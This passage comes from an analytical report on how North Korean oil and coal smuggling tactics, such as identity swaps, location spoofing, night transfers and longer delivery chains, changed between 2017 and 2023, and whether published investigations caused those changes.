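The New Konk kept changing its identity after April. In May it apparently took the name Lian and the MMSI of the Joffa, a scrapped tanker with which it had exchanged cargo in December 2021. Its route that month resembled its earlier runs as the Lifan, which helped the Panel recognise it. A photograph taken on the night of 3 July showed it passing oil to the Chang Hae 2, which delivered the cargo to Nampo. The New Konk's false signal had shown it loitering in the Yellow Sea for about a week, then disappeared on the day of the transfer.

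When the Panel asked China about the New Konk, the Unica and two other tankers, China replied that it had preliminarily found no record of any of them entering or leaving a Chinese port since 2020. This reply does not necessarily contradict the satellite images, because a ship can shelter in a bay without reporting to a port, and port records might list it under a false name.

The New Konk broke down in the second half of 2023 and waited in North Korean waters for repairs. The researchers do not know whether it ever sailed again. Its IMO number appeared on AIS once more in June 2025, in the South China Sea, but they think another ship was almost certainly using the number.

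### What each disguise cost and how long it lasted

A crew can stop broadcasting a ship's position by switching off its transponder. Borrowing another ship's identity takes paint, a reprogrammed transponder and probably forged papers, and it works best when the other ship is similar and its owner will not object. To launder an identity, the operators also need a shipyard, companies to hold the paperwork and a convincing application to the IMO. The Smooth Sea 28 spent most of two years in a dock before the Subblic could use its old identity.

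It is unclear whether location spoofing continued this rise in cost. Nobody has published what it cost the New Konk's operators, and false coordinates may well be cheaper than rebuilding a deck. But the operators needed someone with the skill to invent a plausible voyage, and they used the false positions on top of false names, new paint and periods of transponder silence. The total effort therefore grew, even if spoofing itself cost little.

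Disguises that took more effort did not always last longer. The table gives the time from the first known use of each disguise until a government seized the ship or investigators published the case.

| Ship | Disguise | How it ended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi Kun 7 | AIS off | Panel report, March 2018 | 11 months |
| Xin Sheng Hai | Fraudulent IMO number | Seized at Gunsan, January 2018 | 1 month |
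| Yuk Tung | Another ship's IMO number | Panel report, March 2019 | 9 months |
| Kingsway | Fraudulent IMO number | Seized at Busan, May 2021 | 34 months |
| Subblic | Identity vacated by another ship | C4ADS report, September 2021 | Up to 30 months |
| New Konk | False position | Panel report, September 2023 | 5 months |

These cases exclude any disguise that still works, and investigators may have known about a ship long before they published. Even so, in the two longest-running cases, tankers broadcast openly under identities with matching registrations. Windward similarly argues that any tracking system now flags a silent ship quickly, while a swapped identity is more likely to escape notice.

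Satellite images exposed most of these ships because every disguise falsified something the operators supplied, such as a signal, a form or a coat of paint, while an image is an independent observation. Operators can repaint a deck and have a shipyard rearrange its pipes, but changing the length of a hull takes much more work, and a tanker in Sansha Bay will show up there in an image whatever position it broadcasts.

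The same check works in reverse, by looking for a ship at the position it broadcasts. In a case unconnected with North Korea, SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) compared the broadcast position of the tanker Skipper with an image from a European radar satellite. The Skipper is 333 metres long and should have been easy to see, but the image showed no ship at that position.

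An image of empty sea at a ship's reported position proves that the signal was false, but it doesn't show where the ship went. Finding the ship requires an image of the right place at the right time and a reason to examine it. Investigators looking for the New Konk already knew several of its false names and the bay where it often waited. To find ships that nobody yet suspects, the researchers who traced the New Konk are building a database of vessel movements and using machine learning to search for patterns typical of smuggling.

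## Darkness, smaller vessels and new meeting places

A tanker can broadcast a false name or position, but it still has to lie beside another ship for hours to transfer fuel, and a photograph of the two together is good evidence against both. Between 2018 and 2023, the UN Panel of Experts reported changes in when these transfers took place, which ships took part and where they met. Some of these changes are well documented, while others are based on a handful of sightings.

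### Transfers at night

The idea that smugglers moved their transfers into the dark began with one North Korean tanker, the Rye Song Gang 1. On 19 October 2017 it met the Billions No. 18, a tanker later known as the Kingsway. That November, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Trading, Labor, and Shipping Companies and Vessels* included pictures of the meeting, described it as an attempted transfer, possibly of oil, and announced sanctions on the Rye Song Gang 1. In late December the Security Council's sanctions committee barred the Rye Song Gang 1 from foreign ports.

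Three weeks later, before dawn on 20 January 2018, a Japanese patrol aircraft found the tanker beside the Yuk Tung in the East China Sea. Photographs in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by Rye Song Gang 1* (2018) show the two ships together at 06:30 with their lights on, and apart by 07:30. The tanker's North Korean crew had repainted its funnel and mast and renamed it Song Hae.

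The UN Panel of Experts wrote that a transfer in the dark showed North Korea "adapting its evasion tactics". Catherine Dill, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, agreed when she spoke to Abou-Sabe, Reynolds and Talbot for *North Korea uses pirate tactics to earn millions from sanction busting*, and added that transfers at sea are dangerous and need the right conditions. If so, crews have good reason to prefer daylight, and a crew that works at night probably has a particular reason to.

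But the comparison between October and January is weak. The Treasury gave a date for its pictures but no time of day, so its release does not establish that the October transfer happened in daylight. The Panel compared the ship's paintwork in pictures from transfers before and after the UN listing, which suggests reasonably good light during the earlier one. But a transfer that lasts for hours can start by day and finish after dark. January nights in the East China Sea are also longer than the days, so an aircraft that finds a long transfer at a random hour will more likely than not find it in darkness.

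Japan's later sightings allow a better test. *Illicit ship-to-ship transfer of goods by North Korea-related vessels*, from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists 14 suspected transfers between January 2018 and January 2020. The times and positions below come from the ministry's notices on each case and, for 19 May 2018, from a news-agency report, BSS's *Japan reports suspected N. Korea sanctions breach* (2018).

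| Date | North Korean tanker | Time | Other vessel | Distance from Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2018 | Rye Song Gang 1 | Before dawn | Tanker Yuk Tung | Not given |
| 13 Feb 2018 | Rye Song Gang 1 | Before dawn | Tanker Wan Heng 11 | 250 km east |
| 16 Feb 2018 | Yu Jong 2 | Day | Small vessel | 250 km east |
| 24 Feb 2018 | Chon Ma San | Midnight | Tanker Xin Yuan 18 | 250 km east |
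| 19 May 2018 | Ji Song 6 | Night | Small vessel | Not given |
| 24 May 2018 | Sam Jong 2 | Day | Tanker marked Myong Ryu 1 | 250 km east |
| 21–22 June 2018 | Yu Phyong 5 | Mornings | Small vessel | 440–450 km south-southeast |
| 29 June 2018 | An San 1 | Day | Unidentified | 350 km south-southeast |
| 31 July 2018 | Nam San 8 | Midnight | Unidentified | 400 km south-southeast |
| 20 Mar 2019 | Yu Son | Morning, then night | Small vessel, then probably another | 410 km south |
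| 13–14 May 2019 | An San 1 | Before dawn to next morning | Two small vessels | 400 km south |
| 13 Nov 2019 | Mu Bong 1 | Before dawn | Small vessel | 280 km east |
| 16–17 Dec 2019 | Nam San 8 | Day | Small vessel | 290 km southeast |
| 12 Jan 2020 | Chon Ma San | Before dawn | Unidentified | 240 km east |

Seven of the cases took place in the dark, five took place by day, and two spanned both. Cases in the dark did not become more common over the two years. Less than four weeks after the Yuk Tung case, a Japanese patrol photographed the Yu Jong 2 at 11:20 a.m. with its hoses connected to a small vessel (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by Yu Jong 2*, 2018).

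Some crews seem to have worked day and night. The Yu Son had hoses connected to one vessel at 11:05 on 20 March 2019 and to what was probably a different one at 02:20 the next morning, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by YU SON* (2019).

The list is biased because it contains only ships that Japan found. A crew that successfully hid in the dark would not be on it. Japan also did not list every case it knew of. Its patrols had seen 24 such meetings by the end of March 2020, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Warning and Surveillance Activities for Illegal Ship-to-Ship Transfers* (2020).

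The UN Panel of Experts' later findings are more consistent with a deliberate habit of meeting in the dark. In 2020 the Panel listed night transfers among the techniques it had already identified. The Rui Hong 916, for example, met a North Korean tanker at night in May 2019 with its AIS off and the "9" in its name painted out. In 2023 the Panel described transfers under darkness, usually at dawn and dusk, as pervasive, and said the meetings had become shorter.

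A shorter transfer is harder to catch. If a satellite passes over once a day at an hour the crew cannot predict, it has a one-in-four chance of passing during a six-hour transfer and a one-in-eight chance of passing during a three-hour one. A crew that knows roughly when satellites pass can lower the odds further by scheduling transfers between passes.

### What darkness hides

Most satellite pictures in the published reports come from optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight and so show little at night. Many commercial ones also pass over a given place at about the same local time each day, often in mid-morning, so a crew can avoid them by working early or late. Dawn and dusk may suit smugglers because they still give enough light to handle hoses without bright lamps.

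In early 2018, Japan concluded that the Rye Song Gang 1 and the Yuk Tung were doing something together because they lay side by side at night with their lights on. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2018) gave the same reason three weeks later, when a patrol aircraft photographed the Rye Song Gang 1 beside another tanker at 01:30. Darkness hid these ships from optical satellites, but their lights probably made them easier for a passing aircraft to spot at night than by day.

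Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, and a steel hull stands out clearly against the sea. SkyTruth used a radar image to show that the Skipper was not at its reported position. But radar does not show colours or painted names, and in a coarse image two tankers side by side can merge into a single bright patch. An analyst may be able to tell that ships met but still need other evidence to identify them.

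Infrared cameras record heat, so a warm funnel or engine room shows up after dark. From an aircraft, they can show a ship in some detail. Thermal images from satellites are usually much coarser, and thick cloud blocks them. A few weather satellites carry sensors that can detect brightly lit fishing boats at night. These sensors could in principle detect a tanker's deck lights, but would reveal almost nothing else about it.

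Investigators can also build a case without a picture of the transfer. Between February and April 2021, two Chinese-flagged cargo ships took on North Korean coal off Ningbo and Zhoushan, south of Shanghai, and carried it to Chinese ports. Lloyd's List reports that the Panel received satellite images of these voyages, including the transfers at night. The images also showed the ships in port afterwards with coal in their holds, which would have been strong evidence even without images of the transfers.

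### Small boats and large tankers

Japan's list shows a change in the ships that North Korean tankers met. For early 2018, it names three foreign tankers among their partners: the Yuk Tung, the Wan Heng 11 and the Xin Yuan 18 (later the Subblic). It names no other foreign-flagged tanker after February 2018. Small vessels appear in three of the nine cases from 2018 and in four of the five later cases.

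The Panel also named "multiple transfers using smaller vessels" as a new evasion technique in a 2019 report published by the United Nations. It noted that the ships supplying North Korean tankers were using class B AIS, which is cheaper and omits the IMO number. Small vessels were not entirely new, however, since one had met the Yu Jong 2 in February 2018.

Many small coastal vessels have no IMO number. One of them, the Hua Shun 168, met a disguised North Korean tanker in the East China Sea in October 2019. The UN Panel of Experts classed the Hua Shun 168 as unidentified because it had no IMO number, although the owners of a tanker that had supplied it told the Panel about their dealings with it.

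Small vessels carry little, so a tanker needs more meetings to fill its tanks. A Japanese destroyer saw the An San 1 lie alongside two small vessels six times in little more than a day in May 2019, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by AN SAN 1* (2019).

A later case involved even smaller vessels. NK News' *North Korea turns to smaller vessels to obscure possible ship-to-ship transfers* describes how a Chinese tender, the Sulianhuo1188, twice in one month met a North Korean high-speed boat and cargo ships southwest of Cho Island, off North Korea's west coast. A tender carries supplies or people to larger ships. The meetings probably date from 2022 or soon after, because the article says UN monitors had recently identified the area as a hotspot, and the Panel first reported it in 2022. Experts told NK News that the vessels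 might be using their size to avoid tracking. The evidence showed that the vessels had met, but not that they had exchanged banned goods.

In the same year that the Panel reported smaller vessels, other smugglers were using larger foreign tankers, which had begun to sail straight into Nampo and unload there. The UN Panel of Experts reported in 2020 that, by one government's calculation, these tankers made 64 deliveries in the first ten months of 2019, carrying between 560,000 and 1.53 million barrels depending on how full they were. Even the lower figure exceeds North Korea's annual allowance. North Korean tankers made at least 157 deliveries over the same period. By American estimates, which Russia and China considered inconclusive, the foreign ships made fewer than a third of the deliveries but brought roughly two-fifths of the fuel.

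Direct delivery saved time, and the Panel judged it more efficient than sending a North Korean tanker out to collect fuel from several small vessels. One tanker, the Sen Lin 01, called at Nampo at least 15 times between January and July 2019 and was missing from AIS throughout. Direct delivery was also much more blatant, because a foreign tanker could easily be photographed at a North Korean terminal, where its presence was hard to explain.

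Some of these tankers had little reputation left to protect. The Security Council's sanctions committee had banned the New Regent from ports worldwide in October 2018, after it met a North Korean tanker at sea, and the ship had also lost its flag by the time it began delivering to Nampo. The UN listed the Wan Heng 11 in March 2018, a month after it met the Rye Song Gang 1. It too switched from supplying North Korean tankers at sea to delivering directly, and by late 2019 it was sailing as a North Korean ship, the Kum Jin Gang 3.

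The coal trade moved towards larger vessels in 2019 as well. Between January and August, North Korean ships transferred an estimated 2.8 million tons of coal to local Chinese barges at sea, out of an estimated 3.7 million tons exported. In May, Chinese barges more than 100 metres long also began collecting coal from Nampo and nearby Taean. They made 47 deliveries by the end of August, averaging about 11,500 tons each. Two of the Panel's experts thought these figures needed further corroboration.

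Large cargo ships were also taking on coal at sea. They could carry two to three times more than the ships used before, so the trade needed fewer voyages, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD, 2020).

"Smaller vessels" therefore describes how some North Korean tankers collected oil at sea, particularly in 2018 and 2019, but it describes the trade as a whole poorly. The lack of an IMO number is a more consistent feature. Many of the small oil carriers had no number, and neither did the 100-metre coal barges or most of the Chinese coastal ships that North Korea was buying. Those coastal ships made up about 80 per cent of its purchases in early 2023, up from about half in 2022, yet the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea was acquiring newer and larger ships than before.

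### Where the ships met

A government told the UN Panel of Experts that North Korea was already using at least three transfer areas in 2017: the waters off Wonsan on the east coast, those off Nampo on the west coast, and the international waters between the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea. Later reports described areas near the North Korean coast as "new" when investigators or governments first noticed them, but ships may already have been using them for some time.

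On the high seas, the meetings that Japan saw moved south and then back. Until late May 2018, every position it published was about 250 kilometres east of Shanghai. From June 2018 to May 2019, they were all 350 to 450 kilometres south or south-southeast of the city. By November 2019 ships were again meeting within 300 kilometres of Shanghai, and the Chon Ma San's meeting in January 2020 was the closest of all. These positions partly reflect where Japan chose to patrol, but they don't show the smugglers steadily retreating from the waters where patrols had first found them.

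By October 2020, Australia was on its seventh round of surveillance flights since 2018, and Canada and New Zealand had also sent aircraft. A tanker on the high seas had no legal way to keep these aircraft at a distance.

The UN Panel of Experts described a relatively new practice in the third quarter of 2019, in which ships entered a coastal state's territorial waters because they knew their pursuers could not follow. Foreign aircraft need the coastal state's permission to fly over these waters, and foreign warships may pass through but not stay to watch. Satellites face no such restriction. A ship that made its transfer in territorial waters and in the dark could avoid both patrol aircraft and optical satellites, leaving radar satellites and the coastal state's own authorities to detect it.

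Coal ships made heavy use of Chinese waters. From 2019 onwards, the Panel reported that North Korean ships were transferring coal to other vessels there. It reported that ships gathered off Ningbo and Zhoushan and delivered coal further north, at Lianyungang. In 2023 a government identified another area near Taishan Island, south of Ningbo and Zhoushan.

The UN Panel of Experts asked China about several of these ships, including the Hung Bong 3, which the Panel had tracked to Lianyungang in the winter of 2022–23 while the ship's AIS was off. China replied that the ship had declared one visit from Nampo in January, and that it had arrived and left empty. The Panel pointed out that coastal authorities should be able to follow such ships even when they are not broadcasting.

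Oil transfers moved closer to North Korea. The Panel reported Cho Island as a new transfer area in 2022 and added the waters around Sokdo-ri, further north, in 2023. Chinese ships also gathered about 35 nautical miles from Nampo, well away from the usual transfer sites, according to NK News' *Chinese ships loiter near site of ship-to-ship transfers in North Korean waters*. Several transfers appeared to take place nearby, and irregular AIS signals from at least two ships suggested tampering.

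In November 2019, a Japanese ship found the tanker Mu Bong 1 beside a small vessel 280 kilometres east of Shanghai, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Suspicion of illegal ship-to-ship transfers of goods by MU BONG 1* (2019). By 2023 a North Korean tanker with the same IMO number was called the Kum Ryong 3, and a government told the Panel that the ship had received oil from the Shundlli. That meeting probably took place in North Korea's exclusive economic zone, where foreign tankers like the Shundlli were by then delivering fuel, so the North Korean ship no longer had to cross the Yellow Sea.

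Several of the tankers now waiting off the coast had docked at Nampo in 2019. The Panel calls them "former direct delivery vessels", meaning foreign tankers that unloaded in North Korean ports before the COVID-19 pandemic. Their return to transfers at sea may therefore have resulted as much from North Korea's closed borders as from anything investigators published. One government counted 46 deliveries to Nampo and other North Korean oil facilities from January to April 2023, all by North Korean tankers.

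### From Mailiao to North Korean waters

As the last handover moved closer to North Korea, smugglers added more handovers before it. In 2017 the Lighthouse Winmore had passed its fuel directly to a North Korean tanker, which resolution 2375 bans outright. A transfer between two foreign tankers, however, looks lawful unless someone knows where the fuel is going next.

In its 2020 report, the UN Panel of Experts described such meetings as a relatively new phenomenon. In 2019 the Chinese-flagged Yun Hong 8 took on fuel four times from a South Korean-flagged tanker and five times from an Indian-flagged one, and it usually called at Nampo within days.

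On 20 October the Indian-flagged tanker's captain reported that an American surveillance craft had circled his ship twice, and radio messages every few hours warned that trading with sanctions-breakers was illegal. His ship met the Yun Hong 8 again three days later, and twice more on 11 November. According to the ship's owner, the captain acted under pressure from the charterer's representative on board. He gave the Yun Hong 8's crew paint to change its name to Yun Hong 18, so that he could report supplying a different vessel.

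By 2021 there was often a third tanker in the chain. In September of that year the Hai Jun carried fuel between the Sky Venus and the Unica, one of the tankers that supplied North Korea. The Panel's fullest reconstruction of this kind of relay is from early 2023, and involves the Ever Glory and the Diamond 8:

1. On about 19 January a tanker that the UN Panel of Experts calls "Supplier Ship X" loaded oil at Mailiao, Taiwan.
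2. Two days later it transferred 4,100 tons, worth about $4 million, to the Ever Glory, which flew the flag of Sierra Leone. The Ever Glory then waited near Kaohsiung for almost four weeks.
3. On about 17 February the Diamond 8 left Sansha Bay and sailed south under the false name Shunli. The Ever Glory left Kaohsiung and met it the same day.
4. The Diamond 8 went back to Sansha Bay, then sailed north and reached North Korean waters on about 13 March.

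The journey took 53 days. At the conversion rate used by the sanctions committee, 4,100 tons is about 32,700 barrels, or between 6 and 7 per cent of North Korea's annual allowance. The Panel tracked the Diamond 8 into North Korean waters, where it says such tankers meet North Korean ships and transfer their oil. The last handover of this cargo is inferred from that pattern.

There is more evidence for a second relay. On about 9 March the Midas, which Ship X had also supplied, met the Shundlli in the Taiwan Strait. The Shundlli gave its destination as Dalian, in China, then turned east towards North Korea and stopped transmitting on about 21 March. A government told the Panel that the Shundlli had presumably transferred 1,800 tons to the Kum Ryong 3. The invoice for the Midas's cargo was for almost the same amount. The Midas's owner said that the Shundlli had received only 1,000 tons, and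 that Chinese fishing boats and offshore work ships had bought the whole cargo.

Each handover added a step between the original seller and North Korea. The trading company that sold the Ever Glory's cargo told the Panel that it had checked the ship in January and had no direct business with its owner. A second company had bought the oil and nominated the Ever Glory to collect it. The seller asked this buyer for its customer contracts and shipping documents only on 3 May, seven weeks after the Diamond 8 reached North Korean waters, and waited until July for a reply.

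The Ever Glory's owner was much more directly involved in the breach. The Diamond 8 had been a North Korean ship since August 2021, so the meeting on 17 February fell under the ban on transfers. But the IMO's website did not show the change of flag until 2023, and the ship was using a false name. The owner said that its captain had failed to record the other ship's identity because they met at night and he could not see well. Meeting in the dark thus helped hide the transfer and gave the company an excuse for not identifying the ship, although the company also admitted that some of the ships it supplied concealed their names.

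Payments were also hard to trace. The owners of the Ever Glory and the Midas both said they had no payment details to give the Panel because their Chinese customers had trouble sending US dollars and had paid in cash through underground banks.

Even so, adding ships to the chain created more evidence. The UN Panel of Experts could compare the seller's invoices with the accounts of two shipowners, the tracks of five tankers and the social media video of the Ever Glory's meeting. If a single North Korean tanker had collected the fuel at sea, the Panel would have had far fewer companies to question, and no foreign crew would have had a reason to film the other ship.

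## How far publication caused the changes

Most of these changes came in years when investigators were publishing detailed reports, and smugglers may have read the reports and adapted. But other events in the same years could also have changed how the smugglers worked: the Security Council tightened its bans, allied aircraft began patrols, North Korea closed its ports because of the pandemic, and Russia became a much closer partner.

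Publication could also have worked in two ways. A smuggler might read how investigators caught a ship and avoid repeating the mistake. An oil trader or a government might also read about the ship and refuse to deal with it, which would force its operators to find a new name or a new supplier. Only the first effect depends on revealing detection methods, since the second would happen even if investigators published just the ship's name.

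### What evidence would count

If published methods taught smugglers what to avoid, changes should come soon after disclosures and defeat the particular sign disclosed. But the Xin Guang Hai's crew falsified the ship's reported draught almost six months before the UN Panel of Experts explained, in March 2018, how a deeper draught reveals a secret loading.

It would also help to compare ships named in the reports with similar ships that were not. If only the named ships changed their practices, publication probably had some effect, more likely through the naming than through the published methods, which every operator could read about. Testimony from smugglers or a return to old practices once publication stopped would also be evidence of an effect.

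There is almost no testimony from sanctions evaders about why they changed their methods. Shipowners who answered the Panel's letters mostly denied wrongdoing and so did not explain any change in methods. Outsiders usually attribute the changes to pressure in general. *North Korean trade network adaptation strategies under sanctions* (Hastings, 2022) treats the disguising of trade as an adaptation to sanctions. C4ADS (2021) described the tactics as growing more sophisticated "in response to pressure from and enforcement by the international community". The Shipowners' Club, an insurer, told its members that North Korea had changed its trading methods to evade detection. An operator can learn about detection from an aircraft overhead or a port that turns his ship away, as well as from a published report.

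### What else was happening

Before the Security Council banned North Korean coal in August 2017, foreign ships could carry some of it legally and had less to hide. The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 forced crews to adopt their evasion methods, according to The Diplomat's *Anatomy of a North Korean Coal Smuggling Operation* (2020). Berger (2018), in *Recent Activity at Nampo*, similarly wrote that North Korea's networks had devised ways around the bans. The bans explain why so many ships hid better than they explain why the methods kept changing after December 2017, when the main rules stayed the same.

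Port bans on individual ships explain more of the later changes than publication does, particularly the false identities. The coal ship Petrel 8 had not transmitted on its own identifiers since it was designated in 2017, according to its OpenSanctions entry, and it reappeared only briefly in March 2022 as the Haiyan 8. The UN Panel of Experts did not publish its account of the ship until March 2018. A banned tanker needs a false name to buy from a cautious seller, whether or not anyone has published a method for detecting false names. The New Regent, banned from ports in October 2018, was posing as the tanker Hang Yu 11 by June 2019, when it tried to buy fuel from a South Korean-flagged ship. The Panel confirmed that no transfer took place.

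Publication may have contributed to designation, however. The US Treasury released its pictures of the Rye Song Gang 1 in November 2017, about a month before the sanctions committee barred the ship from ports. If the pictures helped persuade the committee, publication contributed to the disguise that followed. But the smugglers would have been reacting to the port ban, which would have had the same effect if governments had shown the committee the pictures in private.

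Crews could see the patrols that began in 2018 overhead, so they did not need published reports to learn about them. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts reported that suspect ships were still avoiding the patrols by staying in Chinese territorial waters, although two of its experts wanted more corroboration. A year later, the Panel suggested possible reasons why cargo ships had begun exchanging goods off Cho Island, inside North Korean waters. They might be doing so to avoid "monitoring assets", to comply with quarantine rules, or because many North Korean ships could not enter foreign ports. The Panel did not mention its own reports as a reason, but it gave these reasons only as examples.

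Foreign tankers stopped delivering fuel directly to Nampo almost in the same month that pandemic restrictions closed the port to them. North Korea had probably barred all foreign ships from Nampo from late July 2020, and coal shipments appeared to stop at about the same time. Foreign tankers then transferred their fuel to North Korean ones just outside the lock that leads to the port. In its next report, the UN Panel of Experts (2021) described North Korea's trade as "all but stopped by the blockade". A quarantine rule is enough to explain why direct deliveries ended, even though the Panel had also covered them prominently in its spring 2020 report.

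How much a ship hides also depends on whether the nearest coast guard enforces sanctions. Researchers who traced the New Konk for The Conversation wrote that China often "turns a blind eye" to oil transfers in its exclusive economic zone. James Byrne of RUSI told Radio Free Asia (2023) that some people in China condoned the smuggling and that corrupt officials promoted it. In 2020 the North Korean ship Tae Pyong took coal to the waters off Ningbo and Zhoushan, then called at the Chinese port of Longkou to load humanitarian aid for the voyage home. According to one government, at least 11 other North Korean ships made similar round trips. These crews had little reason to fear that a Chinese port would act on what the Panel had published about them.

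Russia's support mattered most after 2022. Four Russian-flagged cargo ships made at least 64 voyages between the North Korean port of Rajin and Russia's Far East after September 2023, as part of an arms trade described in the MSMT's first report. Lloyd's List reported that North Korean tankers were also importing Russian oil. With oil available from Russian ports, North Korea would have had less need for tankers using other ships' names in the Taiwan Strait.

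### New methods, or newly noticed ones

A method usually appears in a Panel report only after it has failed at least once. Smugglers must therefore have started using it by the year investigators first describe it, and they may have started much earlier.

Location spoofing may well have begun before the Panel called it new in 2023, since Reuters had mentioned false positions two years earlier. Investigators also had more satellite images by then, so they would have found more methods even if the smugglers had changed nothing.

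In 2022 a government told the Panel that North Korea had converted some cargo ships to carry oil. Some had their cargo holds and ballast tanks turned into oil tanks, with concrete laid in the bottom to keep the ship balanced. Others carried oil only in their ballast tanks, with ordinary cargo as a counterweight. For years, governments had estimated North Korea's oil imports by counting tankers at its terminals, and had published the results through the Panel. Such a count would not include a cargo ship with oil in its ballast tanks, so the conversions could be a direct response to a published method. But the information was preliminary, and the Panel gave no date for the first conversions, which may be older than the counts.

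The known cases are also a poor sample. *From Pyongyang to Primorsk* (Vassalotti, 2026), discussing the Russian and North Korean fleets, calls sanctioned ships the "visible tip" of a larger scheme. An operator who studied the reports carefully and corrected every mistake would be among the hardest to find. Investigators therefore see mostly operators who did not read the reports or did not act on them, which makes publication look less harmful than it may have been.

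### The tests applied to each tactic

The table applies the tests to the tactics described so far. It has no column for testimony because there is none. "Disclosure" means the publication of a sign or method that the tactic might have been meant to defeat.

| Tactic | Followed a disclosure? | Defeats the disclosed sign? | Mainly exposed ships? | Since April 2024 | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
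| Going dark | No, in use by 2013 | No, the gap is itself a sign | No | Still in use | Hiding port calls |
| Another ship's identity | Older practice, refined from 2018 | Yes, in the later cases | Yes | Unclear | Port bans, perhaps publication |
| Fraudulent IMO number | No, in use by December 2017 | Yes | Yes | False registration continues | Port bans |
| False position | Yes, but possibly older | Yes for AIS, no for satellites | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
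| Transfers in the dark | Yes for one ship | Yes for optical satellites only | No | Unclear | Patrols, perhaps publication |
| Vessels without IMO numbers | Began before, spread after | Yes | No | Unclear | Patrols and stricter sellers |
| Direct delivery | Yes, in 2019 | No, easier to photograph | Some | Ended in 2020 | Efficiency |
| Transfers in coastal waters | Yes, from 2019 | Yes for patrols, no for satellites | No | Unclear | Patrols and the pandemic |
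| Longer delivery chains | Yes, from 2019 | Yes, hides the buyer | No | Unclear | Stricter sellers |

Direct delivery is the hardest tactic to explain as a reaction to published methods. Smugglers were already getting oil past the sanctions through transfers at sea, which 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) calls expensive and inefficient. In 2019 many of them switched to direct delivery, which was cheaper but could be photographed by any commercial satellite. They were evidently more concerned about cost than about appearing in the next report.

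The exchange of identities between the New Konk and the Mouson 328 fits much better with the idea that publication caused the changes. In March 2019 the Panel published its account of the Yuk Tung, whose disguise left two ships in the tracking data under one IMO number. The New Konk's disguise avoided this duplication. In late 2019 someone registered the Mouson 328 as a newly built ship, the Cherry 19, and in 2020 the New Konk began broadcasting the radio number that the Mouson 328 had given up. The Panel found that this avoided the anomalies that would have revealed the swap. It contrasted the case with the Yuk Tung's and thought the newer swaps were more sophisticated.

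This exchange came after the Panel published the Yuk Tung's mistake, and it avoided the duplicate number that the Panel had described. But the Subblic's operators were already arranging a similar exchange in September 2018, six months before the Panel's disclosure. The two schemes may have had people in common. In October 2019 the Mouson 328 was in the Fujian Yihe shipyard, where the Subblic's exchange had begun. It was later renamed Smooth Sea 29, and the earlier scheme had involved the Smooth Sea 28 and an invented ship, the Smooth Sea 22. If the same people organised both schemes, they had worked out how to avoid a duplicate number before they could have read about one in the Panel's report.

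The New Konk had also changed its behaviour before the Panel wrote about it. It last broadcast its own numbers in October 2019, and the earliest findings on the ship that the Panel later cited came from its March 2020 report. The operators may have known that someone had photographed their transfer in June 2019, but they could not have been reacting to a published finding.

The best evidence that publication changed a ship's behaviour is the Subblic's disappearance from AIS after Japan's photographs appeared in the media in 2018. The Rye Song Gang 1 is a weaker example because the port ban came between the Treasury's pictures and the ship's night meeting. In both cases the operators could tell from the pictures that someone had caught their ship, but could learn little about how, beyond the fact that an aircraft or satellite had been overhead.

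Publication may have lengthened delivery chains indirectly, by making honest companies more careful. The AIS switch-off clauses that the Panel proposed, and its account of the Yuk Tung, gave sellers reason to ask who was buying. A smuggler could respond by sending a tanker with a clean record to collect the fuel. Keeping the methods secret would have avoided any such displacement, but it would also have left honest companies easier to deceive.

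### Ships that did not change

Much of what the Panel published had no visible effect on the smugglers. In July 2018, four months after the Panel's report came out, Berger examined new satellite images of Nampo and concluded that North Korea's tactics were still keeping its coal exporters in business. She summarised those tactics, beginning with switched-off transponders, and referred readers to the Panel's report for details.

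The coal ships off Ningbo and Zhoushan are a more striking case. On 17 April 2020 the UN published a photograph of eight North Korean ships anchored there the previous October (Nichols, *Photos Capture North Korea Ships Sanctions Busting in Chinese Waters*, Reuters). On 17 June, satellite images showed more than 40 North Korean and associated ships in the same waters.

The UN Panel of Experts (2020) also found that the foreign tankers delivering to North Korea that year included many it had investigated in its previous report. It later listed seven that had kept delivering between January and September, among them the New Konk, the Unica, the Subblic and the Diamond 8. In 2022 the Panel concluded that, although it had heard of some new ways of importing oil, the same networks and ships generally continued "using the same methodologies and in the same places".

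In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts reported that the New Konk, the Unica and the Diamond 8 were still delivering oil under false names it had already published, as well as under new ones. The table compares publication dates with later sightings.

| What the Panel had published | Published by | Seen again |
|---|---|---|
| Coal ships gathering off Ningbo and Zhoushan | April 2020 | June 2020 |
| Sansha Bay as a shelter for tankers between deliveries | 2020 | April 2023 |
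| The Diamond 8's use of a scrapped tanker's identity, Shun Li | September 2022 | February 2023 |
| The New Konk's false names, F.Lonline and Lifan | September 2022 | April 2023 |

The New Konk's operator was probably not studying the Panel's work for mistakes to avoid. The ship's false voyage in April 2023 may have been a clever use of a name that investigators already knew, since it led anyone following the F.Lonline the wrong way. But the real ship then left under the name Lifan, which the Panel had published in the same report. The next month it took the radio number of the Joffa, an unlikely choice for anyone trying to avoid past mistakes, because that report had also described the tanker's dealings with the New Konk.

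These operators may not have read the reports, or may have read them and seen no need to respond. A false name has to deceive only people able and willing to stop the ship. The New Konk could shelter in Chinese waters between deliveries, so replacing its name would have taken some effort and gained the operators little.

Ships that depended on foreign registries and suppliers fared differently. In 2022 the Panel noticed that owners were increasingly scrapping older ships after their exposure. The Joffa reached a scrapyard in Bangladesh in April 2022, and the Xiang Shun, a mothership that had loaded at the Taiwanese port of Taichung, followed in June. By September 2023 the motherships Sky Venus and Hong Hu had been scrapped too. All four had recently sailed under foreign flags, and exposure put those registrations at risk. The New Konk and the Unica, which had no known flag by 2020, kept sailing.

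This is the nearest thing to a comparison between groups of ships, but it is rough because old tankers get scrapped anyway and all the ships in it were exposed. It suggests that what a ship stood to lose mattered more than how much the Panel had revealed about how it was caught.

### After the Panel

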